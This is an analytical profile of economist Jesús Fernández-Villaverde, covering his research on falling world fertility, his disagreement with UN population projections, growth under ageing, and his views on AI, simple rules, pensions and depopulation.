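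The conjecture is hard to test. Modernity is a worldwide force, yet the paper's main statistical finding is that the worldwide component no longer drives the decline. Both can be true if modernity reaches each country at its own time and pace, but then almost any national trend would fit the conjecture. The Harvard economist Claudia Goldin makes a related argument that is easier to check because it predicts which countries should have the fewest children. Many of the countries with the lowest fertility grew very fast in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation, while beliefs about family life changed slowly. She argues that the resulting conflicts between generations and between men and women lowered births.

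The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution, thought of birth control when he read the date 1978. He accepts that the timing requires lags, and he argues that economic and social constraints make real access to contraception much patchier than simple accounts imply. Fernández-Villaverde addressed the general point in the interview with Thompson, arguing that contraception was already plentiful in the United States in 2000, when fertility was about 1.9, and so cannot explain today's 1.57. That argument works for the United States but is weaker for poor women in poor countries, who account for most of the decline in the paper and whose access may well have improved late. Cowen offered a quick reaction without data, so the question remains open.

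The paper predicts only a small rebound in fertility, as some women who postponed births go on to have children. Its guesses are about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies staying at 1.8. It includes the caveat that AI or a changing mix of families could alter these predictions. Policy is unlikely to close the gap. At a January 2024 seminar recorded in the Hoover Institution's *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2024), Fernández-Villaverde said that very aggressive incentives had raised fertility in some European countries from about 1.4 to 1.8.

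### The dispute with the United Nations

In the UN's 2024 projections, the world population starts to shrink in 2084. Fernández-Villaverde expects this around 2055. Both dates are decades after fertility drops below replacement, because of population momentum. A couple with one child has not replaced itself, but the family is larger than before until the grandparents die. Similarly, the many women born in the 1980s and 1990s had their children in the 2010s, and most of their parents are still alive. So the world population is still growing, even though total births have been falling since about 2012.

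He also disagrees with the UN about the present. He told Thompson he was "pretty sure" that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023, though better data might move the date to 2022 or 2024. He said it dropped again in each of the next two years, which would mean the world is certainly below replacement now. "Terra Incognita" says only that this is "likely" as of 2026. In their February 2024 paper, he, Delventhal and Guner were more cautious. They estimated world fertility at 2.31 and expected it to fall below 2.1 before 2030, adding in a footnote that humanity might already be at or below the true replacement level.

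The written versions match the evidence better. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists estimates of world fertility of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. The usual replacement rate of 2.1 is too low for the world, because some countries have a surplus of boys and in others many girls die before they can have children. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner put it nearer 2.2. The UN's figure is therefore only about 0.05 above replacement, and birth records are too incomplete to confirm a difference that small. The 2025 paper cites a finding that civil registration of births was only 77 per cent complete across 194 countries. Much of the uncertainty concerns Africa, where recent surveys suggest that fertility in some countries may be lower than the official figures.

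Fernández-Villaverde attributes the UN's higher numbers to its incentives. He says the institution would lose prestige if it announced that there is no population bomb after warning about one for sixty years. He gives no direct evidence for this, and he concedes that the UN has toned down its statements over the past decade. The US Census Bureau, which has no such history to defend, has an even higher estimate.

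A more ordinary explanation is the UN's method. Its forecasters estimate all countries' fertility paths together, using data from other countries to supplement a short or unreliable record. This makes them less likely to mistake a temporary dip, such as one caused by later motherhood, for a permanent one. But few countries have spent long near one child per woman, so the model has little data on what happens at that level. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (2023) proposes pooling only low-fertility countries when projecting fertility in one of them.

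The UN's recent forecasting errors support Fernández-Villaverde's position. According to *Financial Times* figures cited by Thompson, the UN had predicted 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the country had 230,000. The UN also lowered its world projections between 2022 and 2024. Fernández-Villaverde says that his own projection matches the UN's low-fertility scenario and that the two sides are arguing about "the second decimal". This understates their disagreement about the future, because for most of the century the low scenario assumes about half a child fewer per woman than the medium one. As a result, their population peaks are some thirty years apart.

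### Thailand in 200 years

Fernández-Villaverde gave Thompson what he called a "crazy forecast" to show how low fertility compounds. If Thailand kept its fertility rate of 0.8 for 200 years without immigration, its population would fall from 63 million to about two million, and 98 per cent of its schools and hospitals would have to close.

Simple compounding gives a far smaller number. Each generation would be 0.8/2.1, or 38 per cent, as large as the one before, and with 30 years between generations there are 6.67 generations in 200 years:

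$$63\text{ million}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{2.1}\right)^{6.67}\approx 0.1\text{ million}$$

This formula overstates the decline because it shrinks the whole population at every step, when only births shrink. The population falls later than births do, through the same delay that produces momentum. Suppose Thailand starts with a constant population of 63 million in which everyone lives to 85, which requires 741,000 births a year. At a fertility rate of 0.8, births drop to 282,000 a year for the first 30 years, then to 108,000, and so on. After 30 years the population is 49 million, rather than the 24 million that simple compounding gives, because most people born before the drop are still alive.

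Longer lives help in the same way, since the people alive in year 200 include some born many decades earlier, when births were more numerous. Later motherhood means fewer generations in 200 years. The effects add up as follows:

| Assumptions | Population after 200 years |
|---|---|
| Simple compounding, 30-year generations | 0.10 million |
| Births tracked, mothers aged 30, lives of 85 years | 0.34 million |
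| The same, with mothers aged 35 | 0.66 million |
| Mothers aged 35, later generations living to 100 | 1.0 million |

Thailand's real age structure would change these figures somewhat, but none of them is close to two million. If women gave birth at 30 and people lived to 85, Thailand's population would fall to two million after roughly 145 years, or after 200 years if fertility were a little over 1.1. So his number is too high on his own assumptions, and a correct one would strengthen his point. He also told Thompson that such a decline will probably not happen, because governments may pay heavily for births and families that still want many children will become a larger share of the population.

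In his chapter with Guner, Fernández-Villaverde makes a milder calculation by holding the number of annual births constant instead of the fertility rate. If people live to 85, the population eventually settles at 85 times annual births. On that basis, South Korea's population would end up 61 per cent smaller than today, China's 47 per cent and Spain's 40 per cent.

### Fewer workers and economic growth

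A shrinking population need not make the people in it poorer. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, argued that economists had misjudged Japan by measuring its growth per head. As a population ages, a smaller share of it is of working age, so output per head can stagnate even when those who could work are producing more. They compared the G7 countries and Spain from 1991 to 2019, counting everyone aged 15 to 64 as a working-age adult. The average yearly growth rates for Japan and the United States were:

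| Per cent a year, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 0.83 | 2.58 |
| GDP per head | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| GDP per working-age adult | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| GDP per hour worked | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Number of working-age adults | −0.54 | 0.91 |

Measuring growth per working-age adult removes about 70 per cent of the gap in growth per head. On this measure, all the countries except Italy grew at between 1.33 and 1.65 per cent a year. The authors also ran a standard growth model with each country's actual working-age population. Calibrating it to growth per working-age adult instead of growth per head cut its squared errors by 76 per cent for Japan and 66 per cent for France.

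The paper's most quoted result is that output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 per cent in Japan between 1998 and 2019, compared with 29.5 per cent in the United States. Fernández-Villaverde told the Hoover seminar that he chose 1998 by going back in time until the two countries had grown by the same amount. Over the full period from 1991, which includes the collapse of Japan's asset prices, Japan did much better than its reputation suggests but still grew less than the United States, by about 47 per cent compared with 58 per cent.

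Several people at the seminar pointed out that workers over 65 contribute to GDP but are left out of the population the measure uses. Fernández-Villaverde replied that this probably makes the United States look better than it should. The share of Americans over 65 in the labour force rose from 11.5 to 20.2 per cent, while in Japan it was 25.3 per cent in both 1991 and 2019. The economist John Cochrane disputed that there is one right measure. He said a government that wants to know how many aircraft carriers it can afford should look at total GDP. Fernández-Villaverde agreed, and the paper says that total output matters for public debt and pensions.

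This result gives some support to those who doubt that low fertility is a disaster. An article in American Affairs notes that there is little agreement on whether population ageing is bad, since smaller societies do less harm to the climate, suffer less congestion and can invest more in each child. In standard growth models, slower workforce growth also leaves more capital per worker. In *The economics of the baby bust*, published in Works in Progress, Pieter Garicano pointed to South Korea, which has lost about two million working-age people in six years while output has kept growing and government borrowing has stayed cheap. But this evidence is early, because Korean children born at the 2023 fertility rate will not reach working age until about 2038.

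Fernández-Villaverde accepts many of these benefits. He told Thompson that a smaller population would ease the pressure on natural resources and let cities such as Madrid replace the ugly tower blocks of the 1960s and 1970s. He and Guner write in their chapter that low fertility need not be economically catastrophic and that its effects are still debated. But he worries about paying for pensions and about losing places that need a minimum number of people to survive, such as primary schools in Philadelphia or the pub in an English village he visits.

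## How he came to speak publicly about AI, and what he says

Fernández-Villaverde came to the public debate about AI through using it in his research. By 2020 he had used neural networks in several papers and taught machine learning to graduate students at Penn, Princeton, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. That year, a conference at New York University marked 25 years since *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, a book in which the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that a few general rules serve a society better than detailed regulation. Fernández-Villaverde considered whether algorithms had made Epstein's case obsolete.

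Fernández-Villaverde released *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* in March 2020 (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) and a journal version, *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?*, in December 2021 (Fernández-Villaverde, 2021). In the journal version's abstract, he answered the title's question "no" and gave three reasons, each more serious than the last. The 2020 paper explains them most fully.

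### Algorithms against simple rules

By simple rules he means, for example, that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, that people trade only if they want to, and that they must keep their agreements. He accepted machine learning as a better kind of statistics, say to warn regulators of a coming financial crisis, but objected to replacing markets with it. If a central bank issued a digital currency and took over lending, an algorithm could in theory set the interest rates that all savers receive and all borrowers pay. Some writers went further and hoped that AI would make a planned economy work, an idea known as "digital socialism".

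His argument starts with how much data neural networks need. The industry's rule of thumb is that a complex network needs about ten million labelled examples, though he has found that about 100,000 can be enough. The committee that sets American interest rates had 292 reliable quarterly observations of national output, from 1947 to 2019. At four a year, collecting 100,000 would take 25,000 years, and the early ones lose their value as the economy changes. A program can sometimes generate its own data, as AlphaZero did by playing chess and Go against itself, because its programmers know the rules of the game. His own neural-network solvers also depend on known rules, since they use a model's equations in place of data.

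The next difficulty is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, and more data would not remove it. People respond to policy, so a pattern in the data may disappear once the policy changes. Fernández-Villaverde used to fly from Philadelphia to Boston to teach, and he would either buy a business-class ticket or a cheap one and hope for a free upgrade. An algorithm could use past sales to learn the price at which he switches. Then the airline changed its upgrade rules to favour people who buy a few expensive tickets, as he did on his trips to Europe. His chances of an upgrade improved, so he became less willing to pay for business class. An algorithm cannot learn the size of that change from sales under the old rules. That requires a model of what he wants and how he feels about risk. Companies can run experiments instead, but nobody can vary a country's interest rate at random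 to see what happens.

He considers the last barrier the hardest. It comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A planner would have to collect it first, and people often have reasons to hide what they know. Penn's economics department, for example, has to assign about 32 teachers to courses every year, which takes a couple of hours in Excel. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course will still ask for a small old one, because the extra effort earns him nothing. If the department offered to pay each teacher's asking price, he would overstate it whenever he thought his colleagues disliked the course too. Fernández-Villaverde concedes in a footnote that some clever scheme might get everyone to tell the truth, but he doubts that it would work for anything much bigger. He thinks market prices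 work better because they reward people for acting on what they know.

A version for general readers, published in Public Discourse in 2021, concluded that AI "will simply never be smart enough to replace the free market". This puts the argument badly. A machine's intelligence hardly matters if the information never reaches it, and "never" is too strong if a smarter machine could infer what people hide.

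Hayek's point also works better against planners than against lawyers who want algorithmic rules. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, quoted in *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK*, expect machines to turn the broad goals of a law into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". Similarly, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, describe regulators computing the best rule for each person and sending it to a smartphone. Property, contracts and markets could all survive this. The alternative to a speed limit that varies with the driver and the weather is a fixed one, chosen by legislators who also didn't know what each driver knows. To defend the fixed rule, Fernández-Villaverde would have to show that the algorithm does worse than the legislature, and the knowledge problem alone doesn't show that.

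His best reply is that people will manipulate any system that tailors its treatment to them. Incentive problems are also the subject of the paper by Barry and colleagues. Fernández-Villaverde manipulates such systems himself. When he set his computer to Spanish, Google classified him as a Mexican living in Philadelphia and offered him Mexican television. He switched to Galician, a language of north-western Spain, and Google began suggesting television from Spain. People also find ways around fixed rules, but they gain less by lying about themselves if the rule is the same for everyone.

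The data argument has weakened the most. It assumes that a network starts from nothing and learns a single task, whereas today's language models first learn from enormous amounts of text and can then handle many new tasks with few examples. But training on more text doesn't increase the number of recessions the United States has had since 1947. There is also a newer argument for simple rules, under which better AI makes them more valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how humans respond, while humans may be unable to anticipate the agents. He therefore recommends simpler and more robust rules for central banks.

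### Three interviews, 2023 to 2026

Fernández-Villaverde discussed AI again in mid-2023 on the Mercatus Center's podcast Macro Musings (*Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde on Demographic Trends, Recent Macroeconomic Developments, and AI's Implications*). He repeated the knowledge argument and added a point about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot explain. He gave the example of his mother, who correctly ranked three white shirts by price when his wife asked her to, but couldn't say how she did it. He doubted that machine learning would ever get around this problem, but added, "Maybe, I don't know. It's advancing so fast."

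He was right to hedge, because the shirts are a poor example. A neural network can learn to rank shirts from pictures and prices without anyone explaining what makes a shirt expensive. In his 2020 paper, Fernández-Villaverde described how networks detect credit card fraud in the same way, without a researcher deciding which details matter. His argument is stronger for knowledge that leaves no trace in any data.

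In the same interview, he was gloomy about growth. He argued that fewer young people means fewer new firms and ideas, at a time when good ideas are already getting harder to find. The host, David Beckworth, asked whether AI might make up for this. Fernández-Villaverde replied that rich countries already make televisions and cars very efficiently and now spend much of their money on restaurants, health and education. He didn't see much scope for AI to improve a restaurant meal. He also argued that national accounts record health output roughly at cost, so a cheaper diagnosis would lower GDP even though people would be better off.

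That is true of GDP at current prices, but growth figures correct for price changes. A diagnosis that becomes cheaper still counts as one diagnosis if statisticians have a good price index for it. His point holds where they measure output by what it costs to produce, as is common for public services. The money and labour that a cheaper diagnosis saves can also go into producing something else.

He recorded another episode of the programme on 20 February 2026. The notes from Macro Musings (2026) show almost 15 minutes on AI, after 32 on demographics. The topics include AI's role in global demographics and "what we know about AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The notes don't include his answers, so they don't show whether he expects AGI soon. But the topic had become more important to him or his host since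 2020, when Fernández-Villaverde mentioned AGI only to say that machine learning was very far from it and that researchers had pursued it "fruitlessly" in the 1960s.

His best-known remark on AI comes from the end of a lecture in spring 2026, probably in Miami: "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning." He called everything else noise. Thompson quoted the remark at the start of their published conversation in May. The Ringer's page for the podcast version, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* (2026), describes AI and fertility as the only two forces that he thinks will truly shape this century. His remark is a deliberate exaggeration that names the two things he works on. In September he published a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, *Deep Learning for Solving Economic Models* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026), which covers deep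 learning as a research method rather than AI's effects on society.

Almost all the conversation was about fertility. Near the end, Thompson asked how fertility and AI interact, and Fernández-Villaverde said they interact less than people sometimes think. He called himself "a bit of a techno-optimist" and said paying for Social Security would be much easier if computers and robots took over many jobs and produced a lot of growth. But he didn't see how AI could replace the closed pub in the English village he visits, or keep hospitals running in regions with too few people.

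His tone on growth had clearly changed since 2023, but the two positions are compatible. A cheaper diagnosis helps a government that pays for old people's health care, whether or not it adds to GDP, and in May he only said what would follow *if* AI brought growth. His view on human contact had hardly changed, though his example was a restaurant in 2023 and a pub in 2026. In late September he discussed growth, investment and a possible bubble with the finance professor Maryam Farboodi in the Knowledge at Wharton video *AI, Financial Markets, and the Economy* (2026).

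### Would AI pay for pensions?

In a system where today's workers pay for today's pensions, contributions must equal benefits. If $\tau$ is the contribution rate, $w$ the average wage, $L$ the number of workers, $p$ the average pension and $R$ the number of pensioners, then $\tau wL=pR$, and so

$$\tau=\frac{p}{w}\times\frac{R}{L}$$

Productivity doesn't appear in this formula, so it matters only if it changes the pension relative to the wage, or the number of people in work.

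The figures for Spain in *Nada es gratis*, 3.6 people of working age per pensioner in 2011 and 1.3 in 2049, show how much depends on this. Suppose that everyone of working age has a job, that the average pension starts at 65 per cent of the average wage, and that AI then doubles wages by 2049:

| Case | Wage | Pension | Contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 100 | 65 | 18% |
| 2049, no gain from AI | 100 | 65 | 50% |
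| Wages double, pensions double | 200 | 130 | 50% |
| Wages double, pensions rise by half | 200 | 97.5 | 37.5% |
| Wages double, pensions keep only their purchasing power | 200 | 65 | 25% |
| Wages stay the same, a tax on other income pays half the bill | 100 | 65 | 25% |

Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that young Spaniards are willing to pay 25 per cent of their income to support the old but not 50 per cent. In this example, AI lowers the rate from 50 to 25 per cent only if pensioners receive none of the gain in wages or someone other than workers pays half. The real problem is harder because not everyone of working age has a job. With three in four employed, the rate in 2049 would start at 67 per cent.

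If wages doubled and pensions only kept their purchasing power, pensions would fall from 65 per cent of the wage to about a third. That would be cheaper than raising pensions with wages, but his own account of European politics makes it look unlikely. In the 2023 interview, he said that the median voter is now perhaps in their mid-50s and that parties respond to this. Pension rules can also undo the saving. In the American system, general wage growth raises each new retiree's starting pension, and only the later increases follow prices, so the saving from a jump in wages fades as new people retire.

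The last row of the table matters most if robots do replace workers on the scale he mentioned to Thompson. The gains would go largely to the owners of the machines, and a system that taxes only wages would lose revenue while the economy grew. If AI brought those owners an extra 100 for every remaining worker, a 25 per cent tax on that income would be enough to halve the workers' contribution. So he is right that AI could make ageing affordable, but a government would have to decide to tax the new income or limit pensions.

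### Hospitals and the pub

He has seen depopulation in the coal town in northern Spain that his father's family comes from. The mines closed, people left and fertility fell early. He said in 2023 that a two-bedroom flat there costs about 10,000 euros, though not one in great shape.

Whether AI could keep a hospital open in such a place depends on how many people it loses. A hospital has large fixed costs. If a region loses 30 per cent of its people, each remaining resident's share of those costs rises by 43 per cent, and AI would have to cut the costs by 30 per cent to cancel the increase. In his forecast for Thailand, where 63 million people become two million, each share would be about 32 times as large if every hospital stayed open, and still six times as large if AI cut the costs by 80 per cent. Surgeons also need enough patients to stay in practice. His claim therefore holds for the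 extreme case but is too pessimistic for the many regions that will shrink moderately, where AI could take over some diagnosis and paperwork and let a smaller hospital survive.

The pub illustrates his point but is weak evidence for it. He blames its closure on population decline, but England's population has been growing, so the village probably lost people to other places, or the pub lost customers for other reasons. Money could also help more than he allows. A country that AI had made rich could subsidise village pubs, and people with more free time or remote jobs might move back. But he is surely right that a subsidy can't supply neighbours where there are none.

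### Forecasts for 2100 and the pace of AI

A reader commenting on the interview with Thompson objected that anyone who thinks about 2100 at all probably regards AI as a normal technology, one that spreads gradually and leaves most of life recognisable. If AI changes the world much faster, a forecast 75 years ahead is of little use.

This objection has gained force in late 2026. In *AI economic research is getting really good*, Irwin (2026) reported for Axios in October that AI tools had become "shockingly good" at much of the work economists do. In the acknowledgements of the Jackson Hole paper, Brunnermeier thanks Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable alongside his human colleagues. The economist Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for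 Taking AI Seriously*. Korinek's employer would profit from such an explosion, so his forecast warrants some caution, but economists can see AI's progress in their field for themselves.

AI could upset Fernández-Villaverde's long-range population forecasts more easily than his nearer ones. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2055, when he expects world population to start declining, is already alive, though AI could still move that date by changing how many children people have in the next few decades or how long they live. In 2100, only people in their mid-70s and older will have been born before 2027, so the forecast depends almost entirely on births that nobody can predict. It is also unclear whether AI will raise or lower the number of births. It could give parents more money and time, but the AI researcher Connor Leahy, in a video that Thompson describes, names AI among the reasons his friends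 aren't having children.

Fernández-Villaverde accepts much of this, and he included a caveat about AI in "Terra Incognita" for that reason. In 2023 he also called his writing on the subject educated guesses, because humanity has never been in this situation before. He has been less careful when speaking. He told Thompson, for example, that fertility would "nearly for sure" keep falling for another 20 to 30 years.

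His 2023 forecast of slower growth is the most vulnerable to AI because it assumes that fewer people will produce fewer discoveries. If AI systems do a large share of the research, the number of young scientists matters much less than he assumed. Growth economists have debated for some time whether population decline or AI will have the larger effect on growth, for example in GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, subtitled "Artificial Intelligence Explosion or an Empty Planet?". His argument about the pub is the least affected, since it concerns companionship rather than output.

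Fernández-Villaverde has said very little about the dangers of AI itself. He takes no position on AI safety, catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate AI developers in the 2020 paper or in the interviews of 2023 and May 2026. He comes closest in two footnotes to the 2020 paper. In one, he sets aside the ethics of AI, including its tendency to discriminate statistically, as outside the paper's scope. In the other, he warns that competing companies running similar algorithms might end up colluding on prices without agreeing to.
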